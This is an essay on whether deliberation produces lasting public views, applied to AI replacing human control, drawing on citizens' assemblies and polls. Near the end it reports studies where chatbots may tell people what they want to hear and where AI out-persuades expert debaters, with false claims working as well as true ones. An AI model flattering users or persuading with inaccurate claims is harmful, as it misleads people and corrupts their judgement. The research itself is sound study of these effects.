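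Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra mixing occurred because people reconsidered their views. People could also have become less sure of their views and answered more randomly. A third survey could distinguish these explanations. If participants had reconsidered and settled on new views, they should change places less than the control group between the second and third surveys, but if they were only less certain, they should change places at least as much as the control group.

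The two polls also show that averages and spreads can mislead without a control group. In the first poll, the control group's answers became less spread out on 69 of the 71 questions, just from answering them again. Among participants, disagreement fell on 43 questions and rose on 28. An organiser who saw only the participants might think deliberation had reduced disagreement on those 43 questions, when answering the same questions again might have done so anyway.

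A third event, held with 38 American colleges and universities, gave some idea of what changes people's minds. Goyal and colleagues had a language model code 6,232 statements from 116 small groups. Groups that spoke more favourably about a proposal tended to move towards it, including members who said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views better, but new ideas made no clear difference.

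This result does not show that good reasons persuade people, which reflective endorsement would require. The model scored a statement's justification by whether it included examples or anecdotes, so a moving story about one unfair judge could score well without being a good argument for AI courts. The study also had no control group, and people's opinions may have changed before they spoke.

### Single-peaked preferences

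A public choosing between several plans also needs its preferences to be consistent with each other. The three voters in the earlier example discounted the future differently, and their votes formed a cycle.

| Share of value kept for each decade of delay | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | B | A |
| Half | A | C | B |
| All | B | A | C |

Deliberation could break this circle without getting the voters to agree on the best plan, if it made their preferences single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged in a line so that every voter likes options less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. With three options, the middle one can't be anybody's last choice, because it is either their favourite or next to it. In this example, each plan is somebody's last choice, so the voters' preferences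 aren't single-peaked.

Suppose that the voter who halves each decade's value changes her ranking from A, C, B to A, B, C. All three voters' rankings now fit the line C–B–A. B beats A because the other two voters prefer it, and B beats C because she and the voter who ranks B first prefer it. The three voters still have different favourites, but B wins regardless of the order in which the votes are held.

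*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) explains how discussion might lead to this. People deciding between coal, gas and wind power might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but more expensive, and gas is in between. They would then agree that the choice was between cost and the environment, but still disagree about which to favor. Those who cared most about cost would rank coal first and wind last, and those who cared most about the environment would do the reverse.

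A similar line for the courts might run from human judges, through human judges advised by AI, to AI judges. Many people's rankings would probably fit this line. But someone might rank human judges first and AI judges second because she thinks a mixed court makes it impossible to know who is responsible for a mistake. Her view is sensible even though her ranking doesn't fit the line, and organisers shouldn't try to talk her out of it just to make the votes easier to count.

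List and colleagues measure how close a group is to being single-peaked by finding the largest share of its members whose rankings fit the same line. For the three voters, this share is two-thirds before the change and 100% after it. With three options and no ties, the share is always at least two-thirds. The closer it is to 100%, the less likely a circle becomes.

"Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy: Evidence from Deliberative Polls" found that groups' preferences came closer to being single-peaked after deliberation. The increase was greater on subjects that people had thought less about beforehand, and among participants who knew more by the end. Participants didn't generally come to agree more about which option was best, so such agreement can't fully explain the increase. The larger effect on less familiar subjects is encouraging for questions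 about displacement, which most voters have thought about much less than taxes or immigration.

The reason for the increase is less clear. People who knew more at the end may have known more at the start, or been better at putting options in order. Participants could also have copied the rankings of politicians they trusted, which List and colleagues recognise would make a group more single-peaked with much less thought. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, question whether the benefit comes from people agreeing on what the choice is about. That would require everyone to pick out the same consideration, order the options the same way along that dimension, and then rank them accordingly. Goyal and colleagues found that a second survey can reduce disagreement by itself, so any gain in single-peakedness needs checking against a control group.

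### What this would fix over time

Single-peaked preferences would solve one problem with collective choices over time. If the three voters each discount the future at a constant rate and their preferences are single-peaked along the same ordering of plans, the majority will favour the same plan at every vote held before the plans begin.

But single-peaked preferences wouldn't stop people from abandoning a plan. With only two options, preferences are always single-peaked, because there is no middle option for anyone to rank last. Majority preferences therefore can't cycle in a vote on whether to keep or repeal the law protecting human control of institutions. If most voters had the same present bias as the voter in the earlier example, though, they would still repeal it in 2040.

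A government that added up each person's gains instead of counting votes could still reverse its choice, as the pair with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.5 did. Their preferences were single-peaked throughout, because they were choosing between only two benefits. The reversal depended on how much they valued each benefit, and single-peakedness concerns only the order in which people rank the options.

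A later public might also arrange the options differently. People in 2026 could see the future of the courts as a choice between more and less human control, while people in 2080 could see it as a choice between quick and thorough justice. Both publics could have single-peaked preferences and reach clear decisions, but the second decision could still overturn the first. Follow-up surveys should therefore ask people to rank all the options again and say what they think the choice is mainly about.

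## Citizens' assemblies and what became of their recommendations

A citizens' assembly ends with recommendations that its members have agreed or voted on, rather than the private survey answers of a Deliberative Poll. Assembly members might later go back to their old views, as the voters in Dallas largely did. Even if they don't, the government might drop the recommendations, or the public might reject them.

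### Ireland's referendums

Ireland's constitution used to ban abortion unless the mother's life was at risk. Between November 2016 and April 2017, an assembly of randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends on this rule, known as the Eighth Amendment. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 87% of members voted against keeping it unchanged. They were more divided about what should happen instead. According to 98FM's *Citizen's Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*, 56% wanted to replace or amend the rule rather than delete it. The Journal reports that 57% chose to let parliament make the law on abortion instead of dealing with it directly in the constitution. Members also voted on the grounds for abortion, and 64% thought it should be available with "no restriction as to reasons" (Irish Legal News' *Citizens' Assembly backs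 liberalisation of abortion law*). The assembly recommended allowing this up to the twelfth week.

On 25 May 2018, about 66% of Irish voters voted to change the constitution. Statista's *Ireland abortion referendum final results* gives the new text: "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." This is very close to what the assembly had asked for.

We would expect this result whether the assembly had persuaded the public or the public had wanted the change all along. The 64% and the 66% are not directly comparable, because the members were voting on when abortion should be legal and the voters on whether parliament could decide. The Irish had also been arguing about abortion for decades, so most voters already knew what was at stake without an assembly. Few people have thought about AI courts for nearly that long.

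An assembly on gender equality, which voted in 2021, had much less success. It wanted to change what the constitution says about the family and about women's work in the home. A parliamentary committee drafted amendments to carry out the assembly's proposals (Oireachtas, *Unfinished Democracy*, 2022), but the government wrote two of its own. Voters rejected both on 8 March 2024, on a turnout of 44.4% (Mehr Demokratie, *No in referendums on gender equality*).

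| Subject | What the assembly recommended | What the government put to voters | Voted No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Protect family life, and not only for married families | Recognise families founded on marriage or "other durable relationships" | 67.7% |
| Care | Oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community | Say that the state will "strive" to support the care family members give each other | 73.9% |

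The Citizens' Assembly had asked for a duty on care, but the government offered voters only a promise to try, and left out care outside the family. Someone who agreed with the assembly could have voted No because they thought the promise was too weak, and someone else because they liked the old article. The 73.9% No vote includes both, so we can't tell from it how many people rejected the assembly's view.

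The two versions of the family amendment were closer, so its result is better evidence of a real disagreement. But the government introduced the phrase "durable relationships", and people were unsure which relationships would count. The amendment fell 18 points short of passing, and a change of phrase moved Morris's figures on immigration by 31 points. Wording probably sways voters who have been through a campaign less than it sways people answering a poll. Still, a survey that gave half its respondents the assembly's text and half the government's would have shown how much the wording mattered.

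### France's climate convention

President Macron set up France's Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests, which a planned rise in the carbon tax had helped to start. The convention asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030 while being fair to poorer people. Macron promised to submit any proposals that were ready to become law "without filter" to parliament, the government or a referendum. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues observed the sessions, which took nine months and cost €6.7 million, and described them in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022).

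In June 2020, the members voted on 150 measures in 44 blocks. They rejected only one, a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28. A lower speed limit on motorways passed with 60%, and every other approved block got at least 85%.

These majorities probably overstate how much the members agreed. Members couldn't reject a measure without rejecting the whole block it was in, and each had helped to write only about a fifth of the measures. They also didn't know whether the package would meet the 40% target. A few days before the vote, technical advisers had rated each block's effect on a rough scale from low to high, but nobody had added up the effects.

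A week later, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals (98%). He rejected the speed limit, a 4% tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

Campaigners at Réseau Action Climat got a different impression when they checked the details. Their *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the government described as partly or fully under way but that were missing from its 2021 budget bill. One was meant to encourage compostable packaging, and the government answered that it was spending €80 million to help local councils deal with food and garden waste. The group's *Tableau comparatif* (2021) compares the proposals with the climate bill at each stage. The members had wanted to ban advertising for the most polluting products, but the final law banned it for fossil fuels and, from 2028, for the most polluting new cars.

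In February 2021, the members gave the government's follow-up an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 who gave a grade seem to have protested by repeatedly giving zeros, whatever the government had done. Without those 20, the average would have been about 4.2, which is still poor.

The most recent independent count is also the most favorable. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) finds that the government has implemented 20% of the 149 recommendations as written (about 30) and another 51% in modified form (about 76). About 43 came to nothing. The government was more willing to adopt incentives than regulations, and responded better to detailed proposals. The success rate is 20% or 71%, depending on whether modified measures count. The convention's members would be the best people to ask about that, since they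 know what each measure was for.

Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls Macron's promise one that the state couldn't keep. Parliament had made no such promise, and its members proposed over 7,000 amendments to the bill. Macron's promise was also time-inconsistent in the economists' sense. It was easy to make in 2019, when he needed to calm the country, but once the proposals arrived, keeping it had drawbacks and he had the opportunity to break it. A government that promised to follow an assembly's recommendations on AI would face the same temptation, and probably a stronger one if its economy had come to depend on the technology by then.

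### East Belgium's permanent system

The German-speaking part of Belgium, a region of about 80,000 people, has tried to make it harder for politicians to ignore assemblies' recommendations. In 2019, its parliament set up a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, now drawn by lot from former assembly members. The council chooses subjects and calls a new assembly for each. Gross reports in *Democracy Is in Trouble. This Region Is Turning to Its People* that about 1,500 randomly chosen residents get a letter each year, and about 30 of those who are interested take part.

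Their recommendations aren't binding, but politicians must either carry them out or formally explain why not (Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, 2024, *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*). Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) adds that parliament must debate the recommendations twice within a year of the assembly's report. Assembly members can attend and discuss the response. The council checks on progress between the debates. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, find that it has gone further than the law requires by arranging regular informal meetings with ministers.

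The follow-up can take longer than planned. In November 2024 the sixth assembly delivered its recommendations on teaching emotional skills in schools. The official timeline of *Ausschuss III*, a committee of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community, shows a final vote on 30 March 2026, so someone was still tracking the recommendations sixteen months later. According to the broadcaster BRF, one politician said in a debate on integrating migrants that the assembly and the council would keep the subject from disappearing.

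This checking hasn't made politicians accept more of what the citizens want. According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or with changes. Gebauer and colleagues looked more closely at the first two assemblies, on care and inclusive education.

| What politicians did | Care | Inclusive education | Share of all 44 |
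|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it as written | 2 | 6 | 18% |
| Accepted it with changes | 7 | 11 | 41% |
| Said it existed already | 4 | 5 | 20% |
| Refused | 0 | 9 | 20% |

The share of recommendations accepted as written is almost the same as in France. The two research teams may have drawn the line between "as written" and "modified" differently, and the pandemic disrupted both Belgian assemblies. But if compulsory follow-up made a big difference to what politicians accept, we would expect some sign of it here.

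Some of the changes altered the point of a recommendation. To attract more nurses, citizens had proposed several kinds of training course that students could easily switch between. Politicians worried about quality and said they would need to consult the rest of Belgium. In place of the citizens' proposal, they suggested making it easier for people with lower-level care qualifications to continue their training.

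The Belgian system has the advantage that citizens get reasons and a later assembly can return to a subject. According to Carnegie UK, in 2022 one assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. The second group may have learned from experience with phones in the meantime, in which case its stricter view is consistent with the first group's. Or it may have reached a different view just because it had different members. The council could find out by asking the 2022 members what they thought of the total ban.

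Size and subject limit how far this example applies. The region controls its own schools and housing, but politicians rejected some recommendations, including one for easier access to patients' files, because they fell outside its powers. Much of what an assembly might want to do about AI displacing people from control would be outside the powers of any single region, and perhaps any single country.

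### Whether members still agree with themselves

None of these records shows whether the members would still vote the same way. The longest follow-up comes from Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members spent six weekends in 2020 on how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Researchers surveyed them twice more, and *After Climate Assembly UK*, by Elstub, Carrick and Allan, describes this as one of the first studies of its kind. Resilience's *Climate Assembly members think and act differently on climate, two years on* (2023) gives the main results.

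| When members answered | "Very concerned" about climate change | Expected the assembly to influence government policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the assembly | 46% | |
| End of the assembly | 56% | 42% |
| April 2021 | 72% | 26% |
| September 2022 | 74% | 14% |

In Dallas, most of the change in policy views had disappeared after ten months. Among this assembly's members, concern rose more in the year after the assembly than during it. Events in the news are unlikely to explain the rise, because the share of the British public who were very concerned rose only from 52% in 2019 to 54% in 2022. About three-quarters of the members answered at least one of the later surveys, and the researchers found that differences between these members and those who didn't respond could not explain the rise either.

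Members may have become more concerned because they kept thinking about the subject. Of those who answered, 68% said they paid more attention to climate change in the news, and 56% said they ate less meat and dairy. People who have changed their diet have a reason to keep believing that it matters. This result is much more hopeful than the one from Dallas, but it concerns how worried members were, not which policies they wanted. A member could become more worried every year and still come to think that the assembly had recommended the wrong policies.

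A panel in Edmonton, Canada, provides better evidence about policies. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* (Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane, 2018) followed a group who spent six Saturdays in 2012 on the city's energy and climate policy. Of the 66 people who started, 55 finished. Their opinions changed in two of five policy areas, and both changes were still there six months later. Boulianne and colleagues note that the few earlier studies had found little sign of lasting effects.

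The Edmonton panel may have done better because its members had to produce a joint report. Eight of them met five more times to write it, and everyone else commented on two drafts, so members were still working on the subject in the new year. Boulianne and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment on energy policy, in which opinions changed in groups that had to write a joint statement but not in groups that only voted. Writing something together takes more thought, but it also puts pressure on people to go along with the group. A follow-up months after the group has disbanded is a good way to tell which of the two changed their opinions. In Edmonton the changes were still there at the follow-up, although one small panel with no control group is weak evidence.

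### Why everyone else may not follow

Even if every member of an assembly kept their new views for life, a policy would still depend on people who did not take part. France's assembly had 150 members in a country of 67 million. If East Belgium picked 30 new people every year for 50 years, the 1,500 participants would equal less than 2% of its present population.

The French public seems to have liked the convention's ideas before the convention published them. In surveys of about 1,000 people each, Giraudet and colleagues found that more than 65% supported every measure that members had proposed for a referendum. They ran the first survey in the spring of 2020, before the convention had published anything, and support was about the same in the autumn. By then, only 42% had heard of the convention, and 74% of those doubted that its members were representative.

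Some evidence suggests that assemblies can influence people outside them. Giraudet and colleagues cite American, Canadian and Irish research in which assemblies increased public support for a policy. In Oregon, small panels of voters spend several days studying a ballot measure, and the state sends every voter a one-page summary of their findings. In experiments there and in other states, reading the summary made people slightly better informed, whichever party they supported. In Luxembourg, researchers described the members of the country's 2022 climate assembly to other people. Some were more willing to accept its proposals if the members resembled the population or themselves, but this depended on what they already thought of such assemblies.

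These effects are modest, which isn't surprising. An assembly member might change her mind about a carbon tax after another member, who drives 60 miles a day to work, explains what it would cost him. She can question him and argue back. Someone who reads the recommendation gets only the conclusion and perhaps a paragraph of reasons. In earlier Deliberative Polls, information alone had little effect.

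Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) compare deliberation to exercise in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. They argue that taking part improves people's ability to examine their own beliefs, weigh evidence and listen to others, and that this ability weakens without practice. If they are right, even a good report can't give its readers what the assembly's members gained by taking part.

People can still decide to trust an assembly, as they trust a doctor, and this may be a sensible way to vote on something complicated. But it isn't reflective endorsement, because they haven't considered the arguments. Their support could also disappear quickly if a newspaper reported that the assembly's organisers were biased, since they have no other reason for it. An assembly member may still remember why she changed her mind, even after forgetting the details.

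The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that relying on assemblies is an illegitimate shortcut around the rest of the public. What the French members did strongly supports her objection. Macron's government had let them ask for referendums on their proposals, but majorities of 60% to 80% voted against doing so for their technical measures. Some feared that people would vote for or against Macron, and many dreaded having to campaign. Others argued that the public wouldn't be as "enlightened" as they had become. They may have been right, but their argument undermines the idea that an assembly shows what the public would think.

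### Who chooses the question, the experts and the members

The members' views may also not really be their own. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) notes that the institutions that commission or fund assemblies often decide the focus in advance. In France, the organisers divided members into five groups on housing, transport, food, consumption and work. These topics all concern how people use energy, so the convention said little about how France should produce it, including whether to build nuclear power stations.

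Assembly members can influence the questions put to them. Members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly (2017) commented on the draft ballot papers and agreed on the wording before they voted on abortion. In East Belgium, the assembly words its own question, although parliament has gained more say over the subjects. Velghe and colleagues report that at least one subject must now come from parliament's leadership, and BRF adds that the council can choose from three proposals.

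The French members removed an item from their agenda altogether. At the start, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax. During a session with economists, a few members interrupted angrily and said they weren't there to make up for the government's failures. The convention never discussed the tax again, and by the end 57% wanted a five-year pause before anyone considered an increase. Giraudet and colleagues see this as members taking control of their agenda. It does show that the organisers weren't in charge, but a few loud members were, and the others lost the chance to hear the arguments. Where the choice of question is likely to matter a lot, it would be safer to run two assemblies with different questions, because an assembly asked how to introduce AI judges, for example, might never discuss whether to have them.

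The choice of experts is a more serious worry, because members rely on them heavily. Of 65 French members, 92% named outside speakers among the main sources of their opinions. The organisers picked most of the speakers without always explaining why, didn't clearly separate academics from campaigners, and ignored some of the members' requests. Speakers took turns and had no chance to challenge each other's evidence.

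Giraudet and colleagues reply that members didn't just do as the experts told them. Most experts hadn't suggested lower speed limits or tighter rules for food companies, and some proposals went beyond what the government had asked for. This is a good answer to the charge that experts wrote the proposals, but it doesn't show that members heard a fair account of the evidence, since people can ignore one-sided advice without hearing the other side. The East Belgian rule, under which members choose their own experts, is better. Letting the experts question each other in front of the members would also help.

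Finally, the members are volunteers. The French organisers reached 11,400 people by phone and chose 190 of those who were willing, matching the population by age, education, region and other traits. They didn't ask about climate change, and the members turned out to be more concerned about the environment and more trusting of other people than the public was. Climate Assembly UK avoided having too many concerned members by selecting partly on how concerned people were about climate change. It may have slightly overcorrected, since 46% of its members were very concerned at the start, compared with 52% in a national poll the year before.

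Organisers can only match people on things they measure, and quotas can't bring in people who would hate to spend six weekends discussing policy. Deliberation may reduce the resulting difference between participants and the public. The Edmonton volunteers were at first much keener than the public on many of the policies. They became more critical as they learned more, and in three of the five areas their opinions ended up closer to those of people who had never attended.

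## Deliberations about AI and the test still missing

Deliberations about abortion, energy and water charges can only suggest how people would deliberate about AI. Since 2022, organisers in several countries have brought together groups of ordinary people to discuss AI itself. They have mostly asked how people want AI to be used, and hardly ever how far people would let it replace them. None of the organisers has reported asking the same people again months later.

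### What people have deliberated about

The deliberation closest to the question of AI courts took place in Norway in June and September 2022. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a Deliberative Poll on whether the government should use AI in deciding which prisoners get parole, where refugees settle, and which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work. The 118 participants read a briefing, talked in small groups and questioned experts. A control group of 89 only answered the surveys. Everyone rated each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

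| Decision | Participants before | Participants after | Control before | Control after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.97 |
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0.88 |
| Sick leave | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 0.80 |

These are big changes for a single day, each more than half a standard deviation. On parole, the average participant went from mild opposition to mild support, while the control group did not change. But the survey question was about using AI "when deciding" who gets parole, and many people may have pictured a human official reading a computer's advice. Someone could support that and still strongly oppose letting an AI make the decision.

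The participants weren't typical Norwegians. Arnesen and colleagues drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207, under 1%. About 61% of participants had a higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. Reweighting the results by age, gender and county made almost no difference, but it couldn't correct for education or for willingness to spend a day discussing algorithms. The poll also took place before ChatGPT came out, so the AI participants had in mind was very different from today's.

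A Swiss assembly reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. It received 734 completed questionnaires and 177 offers to take part, and chose 40 of the volunteers by weighted lottery. Over two weekends in November 2025, the members agreed on 20 proposals, and they pointed out that they had done so without using AI. Several proposals were about displacement from work, including a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and changes to unemployment insurance to help people move into new careers. Members summed up their view on control as "AI, good servant, bad master". They didn't want AI to make decisions in their place, and they asked for limits on how much it can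 decide by itself.

The Swiss and the Norwegians may not disagree. A parole board that looks at an AI's forecast and then makes up its own mind would satisfy both. Or the difference could come from the question, since the Norwegians judged particular uses that experts had just explained, while the Swiss wrote a general principle. Asking the same people both kinds of question would test this.

The Swiss agenda also changed between the survey and the assembly. When the 734 respondents picked priorities for Swiss AI policy, 21% of their choices were for preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 9% were for preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly then made work one of its five issues, but none of the five was about losing control of AI, which came up mainly in the general message at the front. Members chose the issues themselves after hearing from a few speakers. The main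 speaker was a professor from the university centre that organised the event, and one of the proposals asks for lasting funding for AI research at universities, giving that university as an example. Members may well have wanted this anyway, because universities were already the institutions that respondents trusted most. Members rated the organisers as very neutral (9.8 out of 11), but they could only judge neutrality against what they had heard.

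Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run the largest deliberations about AI. In October 2025, it brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people at work, in health care and in housing. When software turns down a tenant and nobody at the agency can say why, people have lost control in the most ordinary way. The national sample is big enough to be useful. If about half of each group supported a proposal, a gap between participants and controls of roughly 9 points nationally, or about 18 points in Colorado, would be unlikely to be chance.

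A month later, the lab held a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, such as booking or buying things. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part, and that six companies collaborated, including Microsoft, Meta and PayPal. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve the final step.

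That condition keeps control with the user, at least in principle. Approving one payment a week is a real decision, but someone who approves two hundred actions a day will soon click without reading. Most participants answered before they had lived with such a system, so it would be worth asking them again after a year of using one. The forum's questions also assumed that people will use agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The assumption is understandable, since the companies involved want to sell agents.

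Britain's People's Panel on AI came closest to the subject of extinction, because it met alongside the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Hopkins Van Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) describes a plan for 12 randomly chosen members, and Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, thanks 11 by name. After a week of talks and discussions, the panel made seven recommendations. These included a global body to govern AI, training for people whose jobs change, and something like an aircraft's flight recorder for AI models, so that outsiders can see what went wrong. Members said they would have liked to hear more about AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction and about how much power technologists have. They also asked the organisers to keep the panel going. Eleven people can't represent a country, but it would have been interesting to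 compare their views before and after three years of rapid progress.

| Deliberation | Work | Control | Existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | Not covered | AI in parole, refugee and sick-leave decisions | Not covered |
| Britain, 2023 | Training for people whose jobs change | Citizens' part in governing AI | Weapons of mass destruction, briefly |
| United States, October 2025 | Not covered | Algorithms that decide about workers, patients and tenants | Not covered |
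| Switzerland, November 2025 | Levy on job losses, career changes | Limits on AI deciding by itself | Not covered |
| United States and India, November 2025 | Not covered | Human approval of what agents do | Not covered |

*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes an American assembly on high-risk AI as the first national assembly on governing the technology. Stanford and Meta also held a forum on chatbots in 2023 and another on AI glasses and similar devices in 2026. The 2026 forum involved 550 people, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. Control over everyday decisions comes up repeatedly in these events, but no organiser seems to have asked participants whether humanity should ever give way to AI.

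### An evening at Harvard

In Norway and Switzerland, people were more favourable to AI after deliberating. Stanford CDDRL reports the same for the 2023 chatbot forum and says the shift was especially notable among people who hadn't known much about AI. These results may not mean that people generally like AI more as they learn more about it.

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares found something quite different in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a public evening at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Soares talked for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes using objections collected from colleagues, and the audience then asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people said how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies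 carried on largely unimpeded.

Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven ranges and 70% is the middle of the next range up.

Something that evening probably changed people's answers. If they had only been switching at random, about as many would have gone down as up, and a split of 29 to 6 is very unlikely by chance. But without a control group, we can't tell what caused the change. It could have been the argument, the speaker's manner, or the feeling that a low number would be rude after listening to him for an hour. Asking a second audience the same questions before and after a talk about black holes could have ruled out some of these explanations.

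Even with a control group, the audience would have been unrepresentative. These people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they were already far more worried than most AI researchers. Newcomers in such an audience may be unusually ready to be convinced. About 180 people attended, so the 89 are only half of them. Another 40 answered beforehand but not afterwards, which is more than the number who became more worried. If many of those 40 left early because they thought it was nonsense, the results for the whole audience would look very different.

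The most useful result is how the changes differed with prior knowledge. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as evidence that people had genuinely changed their beliefs. It may be, but an hour with one persuasive speaker is a poor reason to feel much surer about humanity's future. A representative sample would consist mostly of newcomers, so its estimates could shift a lot in whichever direction the speakers argued.

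The Norwegian and Harvard results are compatible. A person can think that AI would help to settle refugees and also that it might eventually kill everyone. In both cases, the organisers' choice of subject strongly influenced whether people went home more hopeful or more afraid. A deliberation about displacement would have to cover AI's ordinary benefits and the worst it might do in the same event, and it would help to swap the order for half of the groups.

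### AI as moderator and adviser

AI is also starting to run deliberations. Stanford's online platform already uses it to manage small-group discussions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more ambitious tool, the Habermas Machine, which looks for common ground between people who disagree. It writes many possible group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and picks one through a simulated election. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and it produced them in seconds rather than minutes. The paper also discusses several remaining challenges.

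People who haven't tried such a system are less keen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, and randomly varied whether a human or an AI did each one. When an AI did the task, people were less interested in taking part and expected a worse discussion. They minded AI summarising and organising arguments, which is what experts think it does best, but didn't mind it checking facts.

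This "AI penalty" is small, at about 0.3 points against an average interest of about 4, or roughly 15% of a standard deviation. People might also warm to an AI moderator after trying one. But those who already saw large benefits and small risks in AI showed little or no penalty, while the rest were put off. This would be a minor problem in a deliberation about parking, but in one about AI replacing humans, it would keep away some of the people who most object, and the result would then look like public acceptance. Human moderators are therefore worth the extra cost on that topic.

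An AI can also advise people in private conversation, giving them information and arguments. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx tested whether this changes opinions in the same way as a Deliberative Poll. They had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six AI models for about ten minutes. Three-quarters discussed policies from a set of 65 that people had debated in earlier polls, and the rest discussed travel. Average opinions on the policies tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls after policy chats, but not after travel chats. The six models had much the same effect.

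The Deliberative Polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The chats didn't, and opinions became slightly more spread out. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, although they didn't test this. The explanation is plausible, because someone who drives 60 miles to work has no reason to tell strangers in a discussion group what they want to hear about a carbon tax.

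Even if an AI changed opinions exactly as the polls did, that would be limited evidence that its influence was healthy. Hewitt and colleagues treat the change of opinion in a Deliberative Poll as a standard for healthy influence, because participants hear balanced information and opposing views. But they use opinions recorded at the end of each event. One of their four source polls is the 2019 weekend in Dallas, where most of the change in policy views had disappeared ten months later. An AI that reproduced those changes would be matching opinions that mostly did not last. Also, just over half of the policies were about chatbots, so many people were asking a chatbot how chatbots should behave.

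### Persuasion and endorsement

Those chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone. Chatbots told to persuade are better at it than the best humans researchers have found to compete with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policies in text conversations that usually lasted about 14 minutes. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, prepared for hours and could win £1,000.

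The debaters shifted opinions by about 8 points out of 100 and the AI by about 13. After accounting for chance, none of the human persuaders did better than the AI's average. Nearly half of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with a quarter to a third of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, the AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

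The AI seems to win by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People's sense that the other side had made things up was nearly unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

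This is a problem for using arguments to test whether people really endorse a view. Surviving the strongest opposing case looked earlier like a reasonable part of such a test. But if a fast AI can win over nearly half of a policy's opponents in 15 minutes, a person who gives way may have had a good view and just run out of replies, while someone who holds out may simply be stubborn. The test would work better if both sides had the same number of words, a fact-checker checked the claims first, and people had a night's sleep before answering.

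AI also makes it harder to judge the reasons people give. Suppose a woman says she accepts AI courts because they treat rich and poor alike. She might have worked this out from the evidence, or her AI assistant might have suggested it and cited a false statistic. She would sound equally thoughtful in both cases. Interviewers would need to ask where she got the idea, show her the correct figure, and see whether she changed her mind.

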